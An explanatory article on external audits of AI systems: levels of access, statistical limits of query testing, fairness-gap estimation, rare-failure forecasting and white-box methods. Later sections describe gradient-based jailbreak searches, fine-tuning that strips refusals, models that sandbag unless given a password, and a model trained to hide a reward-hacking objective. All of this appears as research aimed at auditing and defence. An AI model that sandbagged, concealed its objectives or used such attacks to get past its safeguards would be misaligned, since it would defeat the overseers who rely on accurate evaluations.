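# What external auditors can and cannot learn about deployed AI systems

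## What an external audit is and what information it needs

In an external audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, people outside the organisation that builds or runs the system assess it, or assess its developer's claims and practices. The systems range from hiring tools that score job applicants to frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In September 2026 executives of six technology companies signed a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. How much an auditor can find out depends largely on what the company lets them see.

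### Audits, commissioned reviews and uninvited research

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as a comparison of a product's actual behaviour with stated expectations, standards and claims. Internal testing can make the same comparison, but the developer's own staff choose the tests and judge the results. Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence objected to this in a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Because insiders know the system far better than any outsider, outside assessment usually supplements their work rather than replacing it.

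In a commissioned review, the company hires an outside firm, agrees the scope with it and often controls what is published. Raji and colleagues cite the hiring-software company HireVue, which commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product. HireVue managed the publication, and accounts of the audit's findings conflicted. In uninvited research, journalists, academics and campaigners test a product without any agreement with its maker, so they get no privileged access but are not bound by a contract. This is not usually called auditing, although it produced some of the best-known findings of bias.

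Most outside testing of frontier models falls somewhere between a commissioned review and an independent audit. The company invites the evaluator, sets the dates and can choose not to invite it back. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to keep relations cordial, as NPR reported. Evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will have even closer ties to the AI company Anthropic, because they are to work inside it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "auditing" for rigorous third-party work with deep access to non-public information. It finds only a few early examples that meet this standard, including METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Because the word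 is often used more loosely, a reader learns more from who set the questions and who could edit the report than from whether the work is called an audit.

### The risk surface of one assistant

The risk surface of a system is all the ways it can cause harm in use, across its components, users, uses and operating conditions. Suppose a pharmacy chain puts an assistant on its website, using a language model it rents from an AI company. Harm from this assistant can start in at least seven places.

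| Part | In the pharmacy's assistant | A harm that can start there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The rented language model | It gives a wrong maximum dose in a confident tone |
| Instructions | Hidden text, the "system prompt", that sets the assistant's role | A line meant to reduce phone calls keeps a patient with an urgent reaction away from the pharmacist |
| Filters | Software that screens questions and replies | A question about an overdose trips the filter, and the customer gets no emergency number |
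| Tools | Access to the refill and cancellation system | The assistant cancels another customer's prescription |
| Data sources | Leaflets that the assistant searches before it replies | An old leaflet lacks a new warning |
| Users | Customers of all ages and intentions | Someone coaxes out a way to obtain a controlled medicine |
| Operator | The pharmacy chain | Staff leave complaints unread, and the same error recurs for months |

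Only the top row concerns the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines a model as the trained neural network and a system as the result of integrating that network into an application, with an interface, data, filters and a setting. The deployed system is the version that people use. Many systems with different risks can use the same model.

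An auditor also cannot check the rows one by one and add up the results. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that refuses harmful requests in a plain chat may still contribute to harm when other software links its replies into a long series of actions. A model with worrying abilities may also do little damage under strong controls. Brundage and colleagues would audit the whole company, partly because its staff may use riskier models internally than any the public sees. In the pharmacy example, this would mean auditing two companies, since the developer controls the model and the pharmacy chain controls nearly everything else.

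### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for what an auditor can access come from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) and added a term for information about the system's surroundings.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. An auditor of the pharmacy's assistant could ask two thousand questions about drug interactions and count the wrong replies. But when the assistant refuses a question, the auditor cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter.

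Grey-box access adds some intermediate information, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose the model gives a dangerous figure for the maximum daily dose in one reply in a hundred. An auditor who asks twenty times has about an 82 percent chance (0.99^20) of seeing no dangerous reply. With the output probabilities, the same auditor can see how likely that figure is without waiting for it to appear. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives this ability to directly estimate the distribution of a model's performance as a main benefit of grey-box access.

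An auditor with white-box access can examine or use the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) and gradients (how much a result would shift after a small change to the input or the weights). The auditor may also be able to fine-tune the model (train it further). Gradients can guide the search for text that makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, whereas an auditor who can only query the model has to find such text by trial and error.

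Outside-the-box access covers information about the system rather than the model: training data, code, documents, internal tests, deployment records and conversations with staff. For example, if an assistant fails to answer a dangerous question, its system prompt may show whether the model lacked the ability or was following an instruction. Charnock and colleagues sort the non-public information that evaluators could use into training data, deployment configurations, internal evaluations and safety mitigations. Brundage and colleagues would add the organisation's records, such as incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs.

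Researchers define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box and a test with the safety filters switched off as black-box. Readers of an audit report that mentions only "grey-box access" therefore can't tell exactly what the auditors were able to do. Several groups have since proposed graded levels of access. The main reason for wanting more access is the argument that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Auditors in older fields have long had some route to confidential information, as they did in every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed, from financial statements to nursing homes.

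### Five ways the information is incomplete

Whatever the access, gaps remain, and some are much easier for the auditor to notice than others.

Sometimes the information does not exist because nobody recorded it. If the pharmacy keeps no log of changes to its filters, it cannot give one to an auditor, however willing it is to cooperate. Measurements can be missing too. Before 2019, the US standards agency NIST did not measure demographic differences in its regular tests of facial recognition, as Raji and colleagues recount. It took an outside audit, Gender Shades, to draw attention to them. NIST had for years overlooked that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

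In other cases the company has the information and withholds it. The auditor then knows what the company refused, and may receive a substitute. For example, OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, according to Charnock and colleagues. Such a statement has some value, but an evaluator who cannot see the results has to trust it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditing standards already provide.

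When a company chooses which documents an auditor sees, the selection is hard to spot because every document may be accurate. For example, some developers report only results obtained with safeguards in place. Charnock and colleagues warn that this can make a system look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypasses those safeguards. Auditors have some protection against such selection if they draw a random sample of the logs, but very little if they read only what the company sends.

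Sound evidence may also describe a different version of the system from the one in use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but the developer may change the model considerably in that time, so a longer evaluation can be more thorough but apply to a version that nobody will use. The pharmacy could also loosen a filter or connect a new tool without changing the model, a problem that Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift.

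Finally, the auditor may see the evidence but be unable to publish it. A confidentiality agreement can forbid publication, or the company may hold a redaction right, a contractual right to remove information from the public report. Auditors also choose to withhold some material themselves. The UK AI Security Institute uses the phrase "selective disclosure" for evaluators withholding test questions about chemical or biological weapons to prevent misuse and keep the questions out of future models' training data, but Brundage and colleagues use the same phrase for a company choosing what its auditor sees.

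An auditor may therefore have excellent grounds for a conclusion while outsiders see only one sentence about it, cannot check it, and have to rely on the auditor's competence and independence. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default, with evaluators sharing enough for others to judge the quality and limits of an evaluation and, where feasible, to repeat it. Current practice falls well short of that. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern what their reports include or leave out, and Conrad Stosz, who chairs the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, called transparency "quite poor overall right now".

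When auditors cannot publish their evidence, they can at least publish the conditions they worked under. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, disclosed that it received four business days with the Astra model before release, though OpenAI had agreed to five. It also noted that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such evaluations, describes at least 20 as often necessary. Readers can use those numbers to decide how far to rely on the result, even if they never see the test questions.

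### Why companies limit access

Companies have real reasons for caution. Even limited access can expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities alone. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. User privacy is another concern. The pharmacy's conversation logs are probably the best evidence of harm to customers, but they also record those customers' illnesses, so privacy law may prevent an auditor from seeing them.

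Security concerns grow with the depth of access. Evaluators sometimes receive versions of a model without its refusal training, which would be useful to criminals. Hurel and colleagues also warn that state-backed attackers could exploit an evaluator's access to steal or tamper with a model. Sharing information with auditors can create legal risks too. Export controls may restrict which information foreign nationals can see, and European product liability rules may require a company to disclose evidence to people who claim damages, so a written finding of a defect could later reach a court. Providing secure access also takes staff time, which is scarce when a developer is close to a release.

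The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own association, concluded in a 2025 report that assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary". That rule is defensible for model weights, but it lets the company being assessed decide what information its assessors need. The reasons above also do not apply to everything that companies withhold. For example, the date on which the pharmacy changed a filter has hardly any value to a competitor. Companies have also argued for limits on weaker grounds. While lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

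Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, can probably contain most of the risk, though they concede that developers may lack staff who know how to run them. That seems right for documents but less certain for model weights, because a single theft cannot be undone. For now, an external auditor who is refused access usually cannot tell whether the company is protecting confidential information or hiding a problem.

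### Enough evidence for which claim?

How much a gap matters depends on the claim being tested. Suppose the auditor of the pharmacy's assistant asks those two thousand questions during one week in March and finds ten wrong replies. This is good evidence that the assistant answered about one in two hundred of the auditor's questions wrongly that week. It also refutes the claim that the assistant never makes such mistakes, though a single wrong reply would have been enough to do that. It does not establish that customers get safe advice, because the auditor wrote the questions and customers may ask theirs differently, for example by leaving out the one medicine that matters. It also has no bearing on whether the chain's staff read complaints.

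Brundage and colleagues word their sample conclusions to match the evidence an auditor has. In one, an imagined auditor reports that three weeks of queries turned up no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This describes what one team found with limited means. To conclude that the system cannot assist with such attacks, the team would need to have tried much harder to bring out its abilities and to have ruled out that the company had concealed something.

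The same holds for systems that judge people. Casper and colleagues observe that a hiring tool can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, so similar selection rates for men and women don't establish that the tool is fair. Companies can exploit the difference between what a test measures and what people take it to show. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, citing a test method of the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that the company was facing legal action in several jurisdictions over how it had obtained its photographs of faces, an issue no accuracy test could address.

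## What auditors can infer from queries alone

An auditor with black-box access can send a system questions, judge its replies, and use those judgements to estimate how often the system fails or how differently it treats two groups of people. The precision of these estimates depends mostly on the number of queries, and for rare failures an auditor may need far more queries than any outsider can send.

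### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an auditor asks an assistant n questions and finds no failures. If the assistant fails with probability p on each question, the chance of n good replies in a row is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a clean test very unlikely, so a clean test is evidence against high failure rates. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 percent: they rule out any p that would have given a clean test less than a 5 percent chance. The highest p that survives is the solution of

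(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" to interpret trials in which no patient had a side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the seminal discussion. They stressed that observing no events does not justify concluding that there is no risk.

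After n = 3,000 queries with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/n, or 0.1 percent. (The exact formula requires about 2,995 queries, a figure that *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives as an illustration, not a recommended sample size.) If people use the assistant 10 million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1 percent means 10,000 failures a day. The real number may be much lower, or zero, because 3/n is a ceiling and not an estimate, but the auditor cannot rule out thousands of failures a day on this evidence. To limit the expected number to one a day, the auditor would need a ceiling of one in 10 million. That would take about 30 million queries with no failures, or three times the assistant's daily traffic. A single failure among them would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

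Public test sets are often much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. A system could get a perfect score on it and still fail on about 0.57 percent of similar prompts.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the queries are independent draws from the questions people really ask and that the grader recognises every failure. Real tests rarely meet all of these conditions.

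This limit assumes that the replies are independent. An auditor who asks 100 questions 30 times each gets 3,000 replies, but if the assistant handles any given question either always well or always badly, the repeats add no information. The limit is then 3/100, or 3 percent, which allows 300,000 failures a day instead of 10,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes similar repetition behind zero or near-zero results that AI developers have published. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, and an Anthropic result counted tasks at which the model had 30 attempts each. Neither count can be used as the number of independent trials. If a developer reports 0 percent without the number of trials, readers can't be sure that there were no failures, since 14 failures in 3,000 also round to 0 percent.

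Repeating a request does help show whether it can ever produce a harmful reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely next word at each step, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74.0 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Fewer repeats can also change the verdict on a prompt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single reply from a model of the same family and size matched the majority verdict of 20 replies for only 92.5 percent of prompts. An auditor who wants the average failure rate in use should therefore use queries for new questions, while one who worries about a specific dangerous request should repeat it many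 times.

A mismatch between the auditor's questions and real ones can distort an audit more than repetition can. Suppose 2 percent of users forget to mention a medicine they take, and the assistant gives one in ten of them dangerous advice. At 10 million uses a day, that is 0.2 percent of uses, or 20,000 failures a day. An auditor whose questions always list every medicine could send 30 million of them and see none of these failures. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. People who want to misuse a system also don't choose their questions at random, so an average over ordinary traffic is a poor guide to what a determined attacker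 could achieve. The auditor may also be querying a different version from the one in use.

Graders make mistakes too, whether they are people or other language models. If a grader misses half of all failures and finds none in 3,000 queries, the limit of 0.1 percent applies only to failures the grader can detect, and the limit on all failures doubles to 0.2 percent. A grader that wrongly flags one good reply in a hundred will produce about 30 false alarms in the same test, and someone has to check them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a count of zero, a question also worth asking about an AI test. A failure rate is also hard to interpret if the report doesn't define failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*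 (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of uses, as in the example above, but repeats the calculation under three definitions: harmful replies only, harmful replies plus any failure to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish.

### Measuring a gap between two groups

Measuring a difference between groups takes many queries, even when the outcome is common. Suppose an auditor sends a hiring tool 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women, and the tool shortlists about 30 percent of each. The standard error of each group's rate, the typical size of its sampling error, is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The difference between the two rates includes the sampling error of both, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or about 2 points. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 4 points.

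If the tool shortlists 30 percent of the men and 27 percent of the women, the true gap could be from 7 points in favour of men to 1 point in favour of women. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so halving it takes four times as many. With 4,000 applications per group the margin is 2 points, and with 16,000 it is 1 point. An auditor who also wants to compare age groups or ethnic groups needs a similar number of applications for each group.

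Whether a 4-point margin is good enough depends on the standard the auditor must apply. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) quotes the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If the tool shortlists 30 percent of men, the threshold for women is 24 percent. An auditor who measured exactly 24 percent with 1,000 applications per group would have good evidence of a gap, but could not tell whether the true rate for women was above or below the threshold. More queries would settle this, probably more efficiently than deeper access would. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found that extra queries and computing power improved estimates of such gaps more than access to a model's internals did.

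### Choosing each query in light of the last

Random sampling wastes queries on cases whose outcome the auditor could have predicted. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above a secret cut-off between $0 and $100,000. An auditor can ask about an income of $50,000, then about $25,000 or $75,000 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries locate the cut-off to within about $100. If the auditor knows how incomes are distributed in each group, they can then calculate each group's approval rate without more queries.

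Yan and Zhang generalise this idea. Their auditor knows the population of applicants and the family of models to which the company's model belongs, such as all linear classifiers (models that add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off). The procedure works as follows:

1. At the start, every model in the family is a candidate.
2. The auditor sends a query and drops every candidate that would have answered differently.
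3. Among the remaining candidates, the auditor finds the largest and the smallest gap between the two groups.
4. If these two values differ by no more than 2ε, where ε is the error the auditor will accept, the auditor reports the midpoint. The company's model is still among the candidates, so the midpoint is within ε of its true gap.
5. Otherwise the auditor chooses the next query so that the number of further queries in the worst case is as small as possible, and returns to step 2.

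Yan and Zhang prove that this procedure always produces an estimate within ε, and that no other deterministic procedure can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer queries in the worst case. Finding the best next query is computationally intractable, so they designed an efficient randomised version. It achieves the same accuracy with a probability that the auditor sets in advance, and its number of queries exceeds the optimum only by logarithmic factors.

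The procedure also protects against a company that changes its model after the audit. If a random sample covers half of all possible applicants in a group, the company could keep its answers for those applicants and change its decisions for the rest. In an extreme case that Yan and Zhang construct, this would shift the gap by up to 50 points. The adaptive auditor prevents this by choosing queries so that every model in the assumed family that agrees with the recorded answers has a gap within ε of the reported one. The guarantee holds only if the new model also comes from that family and still gives the recorded answers. It can also require many more queries. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, a handful of random queries is enough to estimate the gap, while a manipulation-proof estimate needs a number proportional to the size of the population.

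Adaptive querying saves more queries when the model is simpler. Random sampling takes on the order of 1/ε² queries for an error of ε, or 2,500 for an error of 2 percentage points. For a linear classifier with d features and normally distributed groups, Yan and Zhang show that the best possible method needs roughly the smaller of d and 1/ε² queries, so the saving could be large with 20 features. But they also show that for very flexible model families, in some cases no method does much better than random sampling. Large neural networks are almost certainly flexible enough for this to apply. The original software also assumes two groups, so *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) could not run it on a credit dataset that sorts people into four.

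*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) adapted the approach to language models. Its method, BAFA, estimates the gap between groups in AUROC, a measure of how well a system ranks positive cases above negative ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). BAFA trains two small language models to reproduce the scores the audited system has given so far, one with the largest gap that fits those scores and the other with the smallest. The auditor then queries the texts on which the two models' scores differ most. On a hate-speech classifier, BAFA reached an average error of 0.02 after 144 queries, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956.

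That 41-fold saving is the most favourable result, and it came from a hate-speech classifier into which the researchers had deliberately built a severe bias. When they audited OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on guessing professions from biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries and balanced sampling needed 1,748. With a looser error target of 0.05, the numbers were 148 and 212. BAFA also requires a large pool of texts whose correct answers and groups are known, which many auditors would have to create. And since the small imitators may not reproduce a much larger system, Yan and Zhang's formal guarantee doesn't automatically carry over.

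### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Auditors can extrapolate from near misses to rare failures instead of sending millions of queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that a refused request can still succeed if someone repeats it often enough, and calls its probability of success the elicitation probability. This probability is tiny for most requests, but the highest value in a set of requests tends to rise in a regular way as the set grows.

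To make a forecast, the researchers measure the elicitation probability p of every request in a test set of perhaps 1,000. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. They plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line for many kinds of data. They fit the line, extend it to the share they care about, such as one request in 100,000, and convert the score at that point back to a probability.

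A simplified example with two points instead of ten shows how quickly risk can grow. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. In powers of ten, the exponent falls from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the straight-line trend continues, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. Without having seen a harmful reply, the auditor can therefore forecast a probability of about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 requests and about one in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

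Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models of the time, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

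The errors were very uneven. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the remaining 28 percent must have been off by an average of more than three orders of magnitude. An auditor who makes a single forecast has no obvious way to tell whether it is one of the bad ones.

Most of these experiments also used the model's output probabilities. An auditor with black-box access doesn't have these and must estimate each elicitation probability by repeating the same request many times. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests, or at least a million replies in total. Their predictions of whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5 were correct 75 percent of the time. But a request that elicits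 the behavior once in a million attempts will almost certainly not elicit it in 100, so an auditor who relies on sampling can use the method only where the worst requests already elicit the behavior fairly often.

The forecast also depends on ten data points, and Jones and colleagues assumed that later requests come from the same source as the test set. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines test sets that lack a rare kind of request that real users send. The line then describes only the common requests, and the forecast can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real prompts labeled "toxic" and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. Their remedy is to train the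 model so that its rare failures follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but only someone who can train the model can do it.

Other work from 2026 tries to estimate small probabilities directly. Angell and colleagues steer a model towards unsafe replies, sample from the altered model, and correct mathematically for the alteration. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and devote more of their samples to unfinished replies that seem likely to become harmful. Both methods use the model's internal activations, so an auditor who can only send queries cannot use either. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible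 for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

### One failure against many passes

A single reproducible failure is enough to refute the claim that a system never fails in a certain way. Auditors can't prove that claim with queries alone, however many the system passes, because a query they haven't tried may still cause the failure.

A failure is reproducible if someone else can obtain it again, which is harder when a system's outputs are random. The auditor has to record the exact question, the settings and the model version, and repeat the question to estimate how often the failure occurs. If it occurs on average once in 1,000 attempts, a second team needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three, so a company that sees no failure in ten attempts hasn't refuted the finding.

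The asymmetry is weaker for claims about how common a failure is. Kaur considers two possible failure rates, one half the other, and calculates how far different results on 520 independent prompts should shift an auditor between them. The table gives some of Kaur's figures as probabilities for an auditor who initially considers the two rates equally likely.

| Rates compared | Probability of the higher rate after no failures | Probability of the higher rate after one failure |
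|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

A clean test is strong evidence when the failure in question is common. At a rate of 1 percent, the auditor would expect about five failures, so even a test with one failure favors the lower rate. When the failure is rare, a clean test of this size provides almost no evidence, and one observed failure should change the auditor's view much more. A larger test helps only up to a point. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 100,000 independent prompts can halve the odds of the higher rate only if that rate is above about one in 70,000. Kaur argues that for rates below that, people should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

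Better attacks can make passes more informative. Suppose a team's method breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and only 10 percent of safe ones. If the method fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. The team would need about 4,400 fixed prompts to get the same effect at the rates in the table's middle row. Kaur chose these numbers for illustration, and measuring them for a real method would require trying it on models already known to be safe or unsafe. But an attack's success rate is a poor guide to its value, because an auditor learns nothing about a model's safety from a method that breaks 90 percent of safe models as well as 90 percent of unsafe ones.

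### Query limits, cost and account bans

Hartmann and colleagues list query costs, rate limits and data-protection law among the reasons thorough black-box audits are often infeasible. At one query per second and one cent per query, a test of 3,000 queries takes less than an hour and costs $30, while a test of 30 million takes almost a year and costs $300,000. The company may replace the model during that time. If a person needs a minute to grade each reply, grading takes 50 hours for the small test and 500,000 hours for the large one, so the auditor would have to use an automatic grader for the large test and accept its errors.

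An account ban can distort a test as well as shorten it, because the company is most likely to block the questions that matter most. Suppose an auditor plans 2,700 questions about everyday medicines and 300 about overdoses, and the company suspends the account after answering all the medicine questions but only 40 of the overdose questions. If all 2,740 replies were good, the upper limit on the rate of bad replies is still about 0.11 percent overall, but about 7 percent for overdose questions.

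The ban is also a finding, since the same monitoring might stop a customer with bad intentions. But it might equally stop a worried parent, and the auditor can no longer find out how the assistant would have answered either one. Opening new accounts to continue may breach the company's terms of use, so how far an uninvited tester can go depends partly on legal protection. Whether or not the tester continues, the audit report should include the number of queries for each category and the point at which the company stopped the test.

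## What access to a model's internals adds

An auditor with access to a model's weights, activations and gradients can search for failures with gradients, interpret activations, and train the model further, none of which is possible through queries alone. Casper and colleagues based much of their 2024 case against purely black-box audits on these techniques, using evidence from image classifiers and from language models that companies have since replaced. Later experiments have strengthened the case for further training. The results for interpreting activations are more mixed, and depend on what the auditor wants to find out and how good their tools are.

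### Searching for failures with gradients

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether adding some odd string of text to a question would make the pharmacy's assistant explain how to obtain a controlled medicine. If the string has 20 positions and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are a million ways to change a single position. With black-box access, the auditor has to try these changes one at a time. The gradient estimates, for all million changes at once, how much each would raise the probability of the forbidden reply. The auditor tests the few hundred that look best, keeps the most effective one and repeats the process. The auditor has to test them because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a word is a large one. Attackers of image classifiers mostly use gradients and do not have this problem, since they can change a pixel's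 brightness slightly.

For language models, Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box methods are competitive and that people wrote or guided some of the most effective attacks. They value gradients partly because gradient-based searches find different failures, such as strings of gibberish that no person would think of trying. An outsider can also use gradients from another model. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of 2023, came from researchers who optimised strings on an openly available model and then tried them on the closed models. But when such an attack fails, the auditor learns little, because a slightly different string might still work.

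With white-box access, an auditor can also alter the activations directly, instead of looking for text that would alter them. This is easier because activations can change by small amounts. Casper and colleagues argue that if the model still behaves safely, the auditor has stronger grounds to expect safe behaviour on ordinary inputs. A failure is harder to interpret, since there may be no text that produces the altered activations. In 2024 the supporting results came mainly from image models. Altered activations have since proved useful for language models too. For example, Angell and colleagues use them in a method for estimating rare failures.

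### Interpreting activations

Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to show why activations are useful. An auditor might worry that a model answers differently when a user mentions being conservative or liberal. An auditor who can only query the model is limited to comparing its replies, but one who can also see its activations can train a probe, a small model that uses them to predict which political side the user is on. If no probe can predict this, the model probably can't adapt its replies to the user's politics.

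If a probe fails to find a piece of information, that is evidence that the model doesn't use it, but not proof, because a better probe might find it. A successful probe doesn't tell the auditor whether the model uses the information. A capable language model will almost certainly register a political view that the user has just stated, so in practice the test will rarely clear a model of sycophancy, and the auditor will have to go back to comparing replies.

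Activations and gradients may also help explain decisions about people. To find out why a hiring tool rejected someone, an auditor with black-box access can change one detail of the application at a time and watch the score. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such methods often fail to identify which details caused the decision. Asking a language model to explain its output is no better, because the explanation tends not to match how the model produced that output. Gradients and activations give evidence about the model's computation, though Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting them are imperfect.

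### Training the model further

Developers try to suppress harmful abilities by fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests. By 2024 several research teams had shown that further fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo this. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can therefore check what it can do without the refusals. This matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, or if someone might steal the weights.

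A more recent study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), tested fine-tuning and other methods on models that hide their abilities. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests (sandbagging) unless the prompt contained a password. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours trying to identify the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, testing different prompts and using probes, and classified one of the five models correctly. The probes detected deception in one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms, because the first team had given some models harmless but confusing habits, such as overusing double negatives.

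The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. However, it also improved some of the honest models, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. This ambiguity is a serious problem if an auditor wants to know whether a model was hiding something, but much less so if the goal is only to measure its capabilities. Taylor and colleagues caution that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own.

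Fine-tuning can uncover habits as well as abilities. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven models in one of its experiments. Those seven were the ones, out of 13 screened, that showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their replies to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. The result therefore provides no evidence about behaviours that appear less often, which an auditor is more likely to overlook.

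### The hidden-objective game

To measure how well auditors find hidden problems, researchers need models whose problems are already known. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores replies during training, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the language model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Goyal and colleagues cite this result as evidence that access matters, because a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through an application programming interface (API) did not.

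That is weak evidence for the value of internals in particular. Only one team had to rely on queries, and it lacked the training data as well as the weights. An auditor who can search the training data may find traces of a planted objective without examining the model's internals.

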